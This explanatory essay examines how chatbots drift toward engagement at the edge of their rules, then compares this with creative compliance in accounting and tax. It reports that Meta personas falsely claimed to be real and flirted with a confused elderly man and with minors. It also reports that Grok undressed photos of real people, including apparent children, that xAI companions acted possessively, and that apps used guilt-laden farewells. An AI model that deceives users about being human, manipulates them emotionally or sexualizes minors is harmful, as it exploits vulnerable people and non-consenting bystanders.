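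The rulebook's example of a false claim was an article alleging that a living member of the British royal family had a sexually transmitted infection. Meta called the claim "verifiably false" but allowed it with a disclaimer. A chatbot could also tell someone that doctors typically treat advanced colon cancer with healing crystals. This was acceptable, according to the rulebook, "because there is no policy requirement for information to be accurate". A chatbot could therefore obey the ban on definitive medical advice and still give a patient worse information than a sensible recommendation would.

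Meta has had the same problem with its advertising rules. In the fall of 2024, police in Singapore sent Meta 146 examples of scams, and Meta's staff found that only 23 percent broke its policies. The others, according to an internal presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". Creative compliance exploits this gap between a rule's wording and its purpose.

The rulebook did set some limits. It required chatbots to reject requests for nude pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and suggested answering a request for a topless picture with one of her holding a large fish. It allowed pictures of elderly people being punched, but not of death or gore. Horwitz told Hendrix that users could probably post sexualized fan art that Meta AI wasn't allowed to make, but he was fairly confident that Meta would not let a person talk to a child the way it let its chatbots. Meta had evidently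 considered how rules for chatbots should differ from rules for users, and it chose the looser rule for chatbots on romance with children.

### What the rulebook left out

Horwitz found no rule in the rulebook against a chatbot claiming to be a real person or suggesting a meeting. He reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man who had suffered a stroke and recently become confused. In March 2025, Wongbandue was exchanging messages with "Big sis Billie", a persona Meta had created. The chatbot declared romantic feelings for him, repeatedly told him it was real, and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to the train and died three days later.

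He had told the chatbot about his stroke and his confusion. According to Horwitz, who read the transcript, he never asked for romantic role play. A notice at the top of the chat warned that AI generated the messages, but the chatbot's first few replies pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" stayed under the persona's name, next to a blue check mark Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic. The whole conversation was about a thousand words long, so a measure of heavy use would not have identified him as at risk.

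Four months later, Horwitz tried Big sis Billie and other Meta personas. They routinely offered themselves as love interests unless he firmly refused, and they often proposed meeting in person. His conversations suggest that the messages to Wongbandue weren't a rare malfunction, though one reporter's experience can't show how common this behavior was among users.

Horwitz could find no rule in the rulebook against this behavior. It fits Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result that optimization can sacrifice whatever the target and the rules leave out, in this case honesty about being a machine. But their theorem applies only to optimization, and Meta may have designed its personas to flirt. Horwitz told Hendrix that flirting was "fully baked in" to the product. No published experiment on these personas separates the effect of training from that of their design.

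### Complaints that cautious chatbots were boring

Current and former employees who had worked on the chatbots told Horwitz that the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on engagement. Two of them described meetings in 2024 at which Mark Zuckerberg scolded product managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously. They said he was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta had no comment on this.

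Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that engagement rises near the policy line. If the two employees are right, he also thought that limits on chatbots were making people less interested in them. It's unclear from their account which limits he meant. Chatbots can also be boring because they refuse harmless requests, as Meta's once often did, and a manager could want to fix that without wanting chatbots to flirt with teenagers.

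Zuckerberg also gave a reason for building companions that doesn't depend on advertising. In an April 2025 interview, he said that most people have fewer friends than they would like, and that chatbots would probably add to human relationships rather than replace them. Alison Lee, a former researcher in Meta's Responsible AI division, saw a commercial motive across the industry. She told Horwitz that the best way to sustain use is to exploit people's desire "to be seen, to be validated, to be affirmed".

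### The messages about teenagers

The messages from the New Mexico case concern teenagers more directly. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (Reuters, via LexisNexis) describes an argument from around the launch of Meta's companions in early 2024.

- **January 2024.** Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's global head of safety, agreed that safety staff should push to block them because such a product "sexualizes minors".
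- **February 2024.** An employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit conversations with "at least younger teens" and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance. A summary of a meeting on February 20 recorded that he also wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. He preferred to present the policy in terms of choice and non-censorship.
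- **March 2024.** Two employees wrote that Zuckerberg had rejected parental controls, and that staff were working on romantic chatbots that people under 18 could use. One recalled that they had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but that the leaders of the AI team had refused and cited Zuckerberg's decision.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, thought the approach was unwise. In an email, he worried that sexual interactions might become the main way teenagers used the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for"? He also expected a public backlash. Clegg was considering the loss of trust that, in the earlier model, a short engagement test does not measure.

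Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He pointed out that even these documents showed Zuckerberg ordering that explicit chatbots be kept from younger users and that adults be blocked from creating underage ones for romance. It would therefore be wrong to claim that Zuckerberg opposed all limits. The documents include nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, only other people's accounts of his views.

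Stone's reply doesn't address the rest of the record. Zuckerberg could have set some limits and still chosen looser ones than his safety staff proposed. It is also unclear from "at least younger teens" what he wanted for older teenagers. The decision on parental controls is harder to explain by a commitment to free choice, because the controls would have left adults' conversations alone and given parents a choice they didn't have. The published messages don't include a reason for the decision. Cost or a wish to launch quickly could explain it just as well as engagement could.

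### Meta's explanations and the revised rules

When Horwitz asked about the rulebook, Meta removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. Stone told him the examples and notes were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized content about children and sexualized role play between adults and minors, but admitted that the company had enforced them inconsistently.

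Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a Meta representative also called the passages hypotheticals, not actual policy. Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, conceded that earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025). If so, the problem went beyond a few mistaken examples.

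These passages seem unlikely to have been a mistake, because they contained general rules and reasons as well as examples, and employees had discussed romantic chatbots for minors in March 2024. Mistakes can still survive in a 200-page document that several departments have approved. But whether the passages were a mistake hardly matters for the chatbot's behavior, because the people training it used the rulebook. A contractor who accepted an answer because the rulebook allowed it would have taught the model the same thing even if Meta had a stricter policy elsewhere.

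By September 2025, contractors had new guidelines, which Business Insider obtained. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that the guidelines bar romantic role play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. They also bar giving minors advice about romantic or intimate physical contact. Chatbots may still discuss abuse, as long as they don't enable or encourage it.

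In October 2025, Meta announced that it would build parental controls for its AI characters. In January 2026, it stopped teenagers from using the characters until those controls were ready. According to the employees' messages, Zuckerberg had rejected this measure almost two years earlier. The revisions were narrower for adults. At the time of Horwitz's reports, Meta had not changed the rules that let chatbots give false information or engage adults in romantic role play.

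### The internal test shown at trial

At the New Mexico trial, which began in February 2026, New York University professor Damon McCoy testified as an expert witness and presented results from Meta's own tests. NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Meta's chatbots broke content policies up to 67 percent of the time in those tests. But Meta had not released the product it tested, according to Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026).

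A failure rate of two in three would be alarming in a chatbot that teenagers were using, but this product was unreleased. If Meta held it back because it failed, the result could equally show that testing worked. The test also doesn't measure how often released chatbots broke the rules.

The 67 percent is a maximum, so it doesn't describe the product's typical performance. Companies also tend to write safety tests to provoke failures, which makes the rate higher than in ordinary conversations. The figure's meaning also depends on which policies the testers applied. If they used the permissive rulebook, the product was failing even a lenient standard. If they used a stricter one, some of the failures may have been answers that the rulebook allowed.

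The judge considered the released chatbots separately. At the second stage of the trial, in May 2026, Brian Levine, an expert on online child exploitation, explained how adults and teenagers could draw Meta's chatbots into sexualized conversations. The First Judicial District Court of New Mexico's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) notes that Meta spent much of the case describing how teenagers get around its safety tools, yet expressed "exasperated surprise" that people didn't use its chatbots as instructed. The judge found such misuse "reasonably expected" and, among wider remedies, ordered Meta to prevent romantic or sexualized chats with minors in the state.

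### How the case fits the four outcomes

The best evidence of a breach comes from outside the test. In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal found that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual role play with users of all ages, including graphic descriptions of children's bodies. The rulebook prohibited describing sexual acts to a child, and Stone admitted that enforcement was inconsistent. This evidence makes it very likely that released chatbots broke even the permissive rules. Jackson notes that a few targeted prompts were enough to produce some of the conversations, so it is harder to say how often this happened. The date of the version Horwitz saw is also unclear, so it may differ from the one in force that April.

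Romantic conversations with teenagers are harder to judge because Meta's rules conflicted. If the policy Stone described was the real rule, at least some of these conversations were breaches too. The rulebook, however, permitted them, and a chatbot that flirted but stopped before describing a sexual act was close to the rulebook's limit. This doesn't show that the pursuit of engagement kept it there. The employees' recollections about boring chatbots suggest it did, but Meta hasn't published figures on whether looser romantic rules increased use among teenagers.

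The public record doesn't show that Meta loosened an existing rule either. Showing that would require an earlier, stricter version of the rulebook, and none is public. The February 2024 summary shows Zuckerberg asking for fewer restrictions than his staff had proposed, which was a choice about where to set the limit initially. Outsiders can compare the romance rules before and after only one change, in August and September 2025, when Meta made them stricter after a reporter asked questions.

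The internal messages are therefore better evidence for the commercial route than the rulebook alone. They show that executives and safety staff disagreed over the limit around the time Meta launched its companions, and that the less restrictive side won on at least some points. Once the limit was set there, a contractor could follow the rulebook exactly and still train a chatbot to conduct a romance with a 14-year-old.

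## Grok and companion apps

Some companies sell companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal or emotional relationships. If a companion's written rules allow flirtation, jealousy and sexual role play with adults, it can be very engaging without breaking them. The best-documented example is Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. It is available through an app, a website and its account on X, a social network that Musk also controls.

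### xAI's push for longer conversations

*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a February 2026 Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, draws on internal documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI. Two people told the reporters that after Musk left his government role in May 2025, he championed a new metric in meeting after meeting: "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. OpenAI, by contrast, says it doesn't judge ChatGPT by time spent.

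xAI also loosened its limits on sexual material. It had originally advised several teams to skip such material when reviewing data, so that Grok wouldn't learn to produce it. By the summer of 2025 that advice had changed. Someone who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was fine, and another employee's team regularly trained Grok's audio features on sexually explicit conversations. Earlier that spring, xAI had asked staff who shape Grok's answers to sign a waiver agreeing to work with such content.

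These accounts describe a change in the rules more directly than the public records on Meta's chatbots or OpenAI's suicide rules do, because they cover the instructions before and after the change. But they are recollections, and the Post quotes neither version of the instructions. Some employees suspected that xAI would now produce whatever attracted and kept users, although the article quotes no manager giving that as the reason for the change.

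For most of 2025, xAI's AI safety team had two or three people, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. That team dealt with major dangers such as cyberweapons. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned management that the company's AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, but had trouble finding out which xAI team to contact. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the Post's questions.

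### How Ani rewards continued use

In July 2025, xAI released Ani, an anime-style companion for adults. According to Conger's New York Times article *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, users earn points for long conversations, for sharing their hopes and dreams, and for remembering earlier conversations. As they move up levels, they unlock more sexual content, such as the ability to strip Ani down to lingerie. Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X*, a safety review for parents, adds that users can unlock clothing by keeping up "streaks" of use, and that the app sends notifications inviting them to continue sexual scenarios.

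None of this requires training a model on engagement. xAI's designers built the rewards into the app, and someone wrote Ani's personality into its instructions. Siddiqui and colleagues obtained those instructions, which told Ani to expect "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be "EXTREMELY JEALOUS", and to shout expletives when jealous. Another companion's instructions were to leave users "wanting more" and to ask a fun question if the conversation stalled.

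A user named Carlos told Conger that he had been chatting with Ani four or five times a day. When he told Ani that he was married and wanted to stop the intimate conversations, the chatbot swore at him and expressed jealousy. This behavior closely matches xAI's instructions, so it was neither a breach nor a borderline case.

xAI did set an age limit, but it worked badly. The app asks for a birth year, which a teenager can lie about, and Common Sense Media found that the website didn't ask at all. Teenagers who gave their real age could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. But in long conversations, Good Rudi began replying in the adult companions' voices and with explicit sexual content.

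### The images of January 2026

In December 2025, xAI added image editing to Grok's account on X. Anyone could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to change it, and Grok would post the result publicly. On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. Many users were asking it to undress women and children.

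Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualized. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), a study for the research group AI Forensics, covers an overlapping period. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a count by the researcher Genevieve Oh.

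| Estimate | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Two AI models checked 525,000 images from January 1–7; reporters reviewed a selection | At least 41% were sexualized images of women, or 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | AI-assisted analysis of a random 20,000 images from December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualized, or about 3 million, including about 23,000 of children |
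| Bouchaud | An AI model described 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing; 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | Count of the account's images over 24 hours in early January | About 6,700 suggestive or undressed images an hour |

The Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in swimwear or underwear, so its total includes images that the person shown may have requested or not minded. It extrapolated its figure for children from 101 images, which gives a sampling range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and it had to judge age from appearance. When Bouchaud checked the apparent minors by hand, he found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 7,000 of them, though his sample wasn't random and came mostly from before the surge. Even 7,000 would be a very large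 number for material of this kind.

It's less clear how much the images increased use of the products. On January 6, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history but didn't mention the images. Average daily downloads of the Grok app were 72 percent higher from January 1 to 19 than on the same days in December, according to figures that Siddiqui and colleagues cite. Some people may have downloaded the app because of the news coverage.

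### Whether the images broke xAI's rules

xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), apparently still in force that January, prohibited sexualizing children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". Grok's images of minors in minimal clothing appeared to violate it, as Bloomberg's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) noted. For adults the policy was less definite. It didn't mention undressing or bikinis, and a picture of a woman in a bikini isn't obviously pornographic. A separate ban on violating people's privacy might have covered editing a stranger's photo, but the policy didn't spell this out.

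The policy also applied to users, not Grok, so xAI's instructions to the chatbot are more relevant. Ars Technica's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"* quotes some that set "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes and told Grok to assume good intent. A real woman's photo isn't fiction, so the first instruction didn't permit editing it to undress her. But the instruction to assume good intent gave Grok little reason to question whether she had consented.

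Musk wrote that Grok's operating principle was to obey the law and that it would refuse to produce anything illegal. Any illegal image of a child violated that principle. He suggested that "adversarial hacking" of prompts might sometimes cause unexpected results, but that can't explain most of what happened. Bouchaud found that Grok complied with plain requests, such as one to put a girl in a tiny black bikini. The employee who worked on the image generator had seen requests to undress people since the spring of 2025 and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time.

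### The company's response

In its first official statement, on January 3, X blamed users and threatened to suspend them, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). On January 8, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which critics saw as charging for abuse. On January 14, X announced that it had blocked the account from editing images of real people "in revealing clothing such as bikinis" (Bloomberg, *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People*, 2026).

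Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account largely ignored requests for bikinis after that, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Producing images just inside the new limit looks like edge behavior, but users' requests could have led to it without any training for engagement. The limit didn't apply to the app or website. When nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), it sometimes complied with their requests even after they warned that the person pictured hadn't consented.

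SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since bought xAI, and the AI business is now called SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since August, explicitly prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons". As with Meta's rules on romance, the written rule became stricter after a public scandal.

Virginia and Oregon sued in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards were "not a failure but a feature", according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). SpaceXSI replied that it acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Its claim to have acted promptly is hard to accept, given the warnings from X's safety staff and a complaint about undressed photos that drew more than 27 million views on X in June 2025. New Mexico's complaint, filed separately on December 1, also alleges years of ignored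 warnings, according to *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (MadRobot, 2026).

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Other companion apps use emotional appeals too. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies. The abstract calls these "real farewells", although the users were simulated.

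Five of the apps used manipulative tactics in 37.4 percent of replies on average. The rate was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never used them, as De Freitas and colleagues had predicted. Its result shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. But Flourish is only one app and differs from the others in many ways, so its result can't show that the business model caused the difference.

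Training for engagement doesn't easily explain the differences among the other five. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, yet in their study of the company, Irvine and colleagues selected replies to keep users writing. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the tactics come from training or developers' instructions, or whether the designers are aware of them.

### What the tactics gain and cost

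To see whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 US adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could leave at any time. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using an app that replied that way.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intent to leave the app (0–100) |
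|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something more to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Complaining that it's too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

The abstract's claim that engagement rose "up to 14×" comes from the message counts. People who got the hint sent about three more messages than those who got the neutral reply, and spent less than 90 extra seconds in the chat. The hint was mild: "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Most people would answer that out of curiosity. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint made them more curious but didn't make them expect to enjoy continuing.

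Some of the extra messages were protests. Anger helped explain why people wrote more, but not why they stayed longer. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone kept writing after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

Pleading and grabbing made people much more inclined to quit, so a company that looked beyond the next few minutes would have reason to drop those tactics. The hint held people longest and had no measurable downside, not even the loss of trust that kept the best point below the limit in the earlier model. On this evidence, only a rule would give a company reason to avoid it. But people were imagining a single exchange, and they might tire of the hint if they met it every night.

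If the apps had been strongly optimized for time or messages, they should have used the hint most often. It appeared in only 15.5 percent of the manipulative replies, while complaints that the user was leaving too soon, one of the weaker tactics, appeared in 34 percent. The apps may be imitating clingy characters from fiction, or they may be optimized for something else.

It's also unclear whether any of these replies broke the apps' own rules, because De Freitas and colleagues compare the tactics with legal definitions of manipulative design, not with those rules. xAI did instruct Ani to be possessive.

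### Benefits and dependence

One argument for companion apps is that adults choose to use them. Alex Cardinell, who founded the companion app Nomi AI, told Conger that many of his users are divorced or widowed, and that they can withdraw consent "by just closing the app". OpenAI also appealed to adult freedom when it planned to allow erotica in ChatGPT. The argument is strong for private conversations with an invented character, as long as age checks work, but it doesn't justify editing photos of strangers, who haven't agreed to it.

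The farewell experiments weaken Cardinell's point slightly, because the tactics take effect just when people try to close the app. But participants still left, usually within minutes. They had used the chatbot for at most 15 minutes, so the results can't show how someone would respond after months of attachment.

There is some evidence that companions relieve loneliness. An earlier study by De Freitas and other colleagues found that they do, and attributed the effect to people feeling heard. In one part of the study, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. A week is too short to reveal dependence, but the finding suggests that a companion can help without keeping people talking for as long as possible. Vivian, who talks to xAI's male companion Valentine every day, sometimes for hours, told Conger that she had become happier and more creative and had gone back to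 writing poetry.

About half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to an earlier study by De Freitas described in Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). When Replika removed erotic role play, users reported reactions resembling grief. These reactions show how much a company can hurt its users by changing a product, but they don't prove that the companions were harmful, since people also grieve for things that were good for them.

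The evidence of harmful dependence is weaker. OpenAI's joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found only a correlation between heavy use and harm. Common Sense Media found that Grok's companions acted possessively and presented themselves as more understanding and trustworthy than users' real friends. Its testers documented the companions' behavior but did not follow users to see whether they lost friends. Separating the benefits from the harm would take a longer experiment in which some people got a companion with levels, streaks and notifications and others got the same companion without them.

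## Avoidance in accounting and tax under rules and under principles

Chatbots apparently broke both Meta's rulebook, which relied on fine distinctions, and OpenAI's ban on sycophancy, which relied on judgment. Accountants and tax lawyers have argued for decades about which approach works better. Rule-based regulation uses specific instructions whose application is mostly settled in advance, such as "report every loan above $10,000". Principle-based regulation uses general standards that someone has to interpret in each case, such as "give a fair picture of the company's debts". Companies often have a lot to gain by avoiding either kind, and published accounts and court cases show how they have tried.

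### Why precise rules are easy to avoid

*When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001) describes four responses to a tax law. People may pay willingly, pay while complaining, or break the law by hiding income. Those who can afford good lawyers can also try creative compliance, obeying the letter of the law but not its purpose. This is safer than hiding income. If a court rejects the arrangement, they may owe the tax, but they largely avoid the penalties and disgrace of fraud because they can argue that they were applying the law.

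Creative compliers look for gaps in the law, exemptions they can fit into, and rigid definitions or thresholds. McBarnet calls precise rules "recipes for avoidance" because anyone who reads the definition knows what to change. Lawmakers still have good reasons to write such rules. Picciotto's *Constructing Compliance* (2004) quotes a 1991 article by McBarnet and Christopher Whelan that lists uniformity, consistency and predictability among the aims of this approach, which they call formalism. But if taxpayers can predict how officials will apply a rule, they can also design a transaction knowing officials will accept it.

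Tightening a rule often moves the avoidance elsewhere. British employers once paid large bonuses in shares, which were exempt from national insurance, a payroll tax. The government extended the tax to any commodity traded on a recognized exchange. Employers then paid bonuses in fine wine, which was easy to sell but wasn't traded on a recognized exchange.

In a more elaborate example, British parent companies had to include their subsidiaries' debts in their accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, a company was a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its equity or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could avoid both tests by taking half the shares, giving its bank the other half, and letting each appoint half the directors. The parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one, so with three directors on each side, the parent won every vote by six to three, yet the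 company was legally not its subsidiary. In 1989 Parliament adopted a much broader definition based on whether the parent actually exercised control. Companies responded with joint ventures split exactly in half, claiming that neither owner exercised control, so the debts appeared in neither owner's accounts.

Banks have treated new rules in much the same way. *Financial Engineering or Legal Engineering?* (McBarnet, 2010) describes how an international bank analyzed the US accounting rules that followed the collapse of the energy company Enron. These rules required whoever held most of the economic interest in certain off-balance-sheet entities to report them. In its 2003 analysis, the bank considered using an exemption or spreading the interests among many parties. Its "holy grail" was a defensible way to measure the interests without closely matching who bore the risk. The bank could then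 disperse the measured interests while leaving the real risks and benefits where they were.

McBarnet's work draws on about 25 years of interviews with lawyers, accountants, bankers and regulators. The interviews are good evidence of how avoidance works and how openly professionals discuss it, but weaker evidence of how common it is. They can't show how much avoidance would have happened under vaguer laws.

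### The 90 percent lease test

For decades, US accounting rules divided leases into two kinds. A capital lease resembled a purchase on credit, so the company had to show the asset and the debt on its balance sheet. An operating lease counted as ordinary rent and stayed off the balance sheet. A lease was capital if it transferred ownership, included an option to buy at a bargain price, lasted at least 75 percent of the asset's useful life, or required payments whose present value was at least 90 percent of the asset's value. Present value is what future payments are worth today after allowing for interest.

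Suppose a company leases a $10 million machine for ten years, the machine will last fourteen years, and the interest rate is 6 percent. Payments of $1 at the end of each year of the lease are worth about $7.36 today. Rent of about $1,222,800 a year therefore has a present value of $9 million, or 90 percent of the machine's value, so the company has to report a debt of $9 million. If the owner lowers the rent by about $1,360 a year, the present value falls to $8.99 million, or 89.9 percent, and the company no longer reports the lease as debt on its balance sheet. If the company has $30 million of other debt and $20 million of equity, its reported ratio of debt to equity is 1.95 with the first lease and 1.5 with the second, although its obligations are almost identical.

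Many companies took advantage of this. Staff at the US securities regulator, the SEC (2005), found a "clustering" of leases whose terms came close to the limits without crossing them. Their report described leasing as "an industry unto itself" (quoted in CFO, a magazine for finance executives). Airlines' payments on operating leases averaged about 26 times their payments on capital leases. The staff estimated that US companies owed roughly $1.25 trillion under operating leases that didn't appear on their balance sheets (cited by Posner, writing for the law firm Cooley).

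That total overstates the avoidance because it includes ordinary rentals that companies would have arranged the same way under any rule. The clustering is better evidence, because an outside body chose the thresholds and nothing about renting an aircraft would otherwise lead companies to settle on 89 percent.

In 2016, the US standard-setter decided to put nearly all leases on the balance sheet, which removed most of the reward for staying below 90 percent. It exempted leases of twelve months or less, so companies can still aim for a threshold, but a one-year lease is a poor fit for a company that needs an aircraft for many years.

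### Lehman Brothers' Repo 105

The investment bank Lehman Brothers used a similar method on a much larger scale before it went bankrupt in September 2008. Banks often borrow through repurchase agreements, or repos. They hand over securities in exchange for cash and agree to buy them back days later at a slightly higher price. This is a loan with the securities as collateral, and banks normally report it as one.

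Under the accounting standard then in force, a bank could report a repo as a sale only if it had given up control of the securities. It kept control if the cash it held would cover "substantially all" the cost of replacing them. The standard left this to judgment but gave as a guide that arrangements with around 98 to 102 percent collateral typically qualified as keeping control. In an ordinary repo, Lehman handed over about 2 percent more in securities than it received in cash. In the version it called Repo 105, it handed over at least $105 of securities for every $100 of cash. The cash then covered only about 95 percent of the replacement cost, so Lehman concluded that it had made a sale.

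Suppose a bank has net assets of $340 billion and equity of $25 billion, so its leverage ratio is 13.6.

1. It transfers $52.5 billion of bonds and receives $50 billion in cash. It also records an asset of $2.5 billion, because it has a contract to buy the bonds back for less than they are worth. Total assets are still $340 billion.
2. It uses the cash to repay other debts. Its assets fall to $290 billion and its leverage ratio to 11.6.
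3. A few days after the quarter ends, it borrows $50 billion again, buys back the bonds, and returns to a ratio of 13.6.

Lehman did this at the end of each quarter as investors and rating agencies were pressing banks to reduce their leverage.

| Quarter ending | Repo 105 use | Reported leverage | Leverage without Repo 105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 |
| February 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 |
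| May 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 |

Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders, but it paid extra for the accounting treatment. In an April 2008 email, Bart McDade, a senior executive, called the practice "another drug we r on". Lehman couldn't find a US law firm willing to confirm that the transfers were true sales, so it ran them through its London subsidiary, relying on a legal opinion under English law.

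The accounting rule behind Repo 105 used a vague phrase, "substantially all," though the case is often given as an example of what goes wrong with precise rules. Lehman treated the percentages that illustrated the phrase as a boundary and arranged its transactions to fall outside it. A company can also claim to comply with an outside rule while breaking an internal one. By January 2008, Lehman had capped its Repo 105 transactions at $25 billion, but at the end of each of the next two quarters it used about twice that much.

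The court-ordered investigation into Lehman's bankruptcy found enough evidence to support a claim that the bank's reports were misleading, because Lehman never disclosed the practice and told readers that it treated repos as loans. That finding held whether or not Lehman had met the accounting standard, which the investigation didn't decide. The general duty not to mislead covered conduct that the standard may have allowed, but nobody enforced that duty in time to warn investors.

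### Evidence from auditors and finance chiefs

*Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions* (Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley, 2002) compared precise and imprecise standards by surveying 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms. The auditors described 515 times they believed a client had tried to manage its earnings, which means using accounting choices to make profits look higher or lower. They also recalled whether they had made the client correct its accounts.

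Under precise standards, managers tended to structure transactions to fit the rule, and auditors were less likely to demand corrections to those transactions. Under imprecise standards, managers tended to rely on favorable judgments without structuring a transaction, and auditors were more lenient about those judgments too. Nelson and colleagues therefore found that the method of earnings management varied with the precision of the standard, but they did not find evidence that imprecise standards stop it. Auditors were also more likely to demand corrections from small clients, which suggests that enforcement depended partly on who the client was.

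The survey covers only attempts that auditors noticed and remembered, so it leaves out successful concealment. The auditors also had to infer what managers intended. Companies may differ in ways that affect both the standards they deal with and how honestly they report.

*Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments in which chief financial officers made reporting decisions under either a more precise or a less precise standard. Those with the less precise standard were less likely to report aggressively, meaning to choose the treatment that made the company look better. They also agreed with one another more, although critics of principles often predict that vague standards will produce inconsistent accounts.

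Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors that oversees its financial reporting. A strong committee made aggressive reporting less likely under the precise standard but made no detectable difference under the less precise one. Strong internal oversight may therefore partly offset the weakness of precise rules.

The experiments support using principles, but the officers weren't risking their own bonuses or their company's share price. They may also have expected someone to challenge a doubtful judgment, as regulators and courts sometimes do. If so, the result may not hold where nobody checks such judgments.

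### How principles turn into rules

Companies subject to a principle usually ask what it means in practice, and the answers can become new rules for them to get around. To stop companies from hiding debts, Britain's Accounting Standards Board required them to report the substance of a transaction, not just its legal form. According to McBarnet, the standard took nine years and four drafts. Critics called it vague, and the board supplied detailed examples. Some companies then studied the examples for ways around them.

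Court decisions can have the same effect. In 1981, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected a tax scheme that created an artificial loss through a circle of loans and share deals. The judges remarked that the transactions had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". They meant to establish that courts would consider what a scheme really did, but tax advisers treated their remarks as a list of things to fix. Later schemes included a business purpose, recorded in meeting minutes, and spread the steps over a longer period.

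An older example comes from Picciotto's history of international tax. British courts held that a company was resident where its "central management and control" took place. The diamond company De Beers had its head office and mines in South Africa, but in 1906 the House of Lords held that it was resident in Britain because its directors made the important decisions in London. Multinational groups later used the same test to reduce their British tax. They set up affiliates that were supposedly managed offshore and deducted payments to them from their British profits. The broad question of who ran a company had narrowed to where its directors made decisions.

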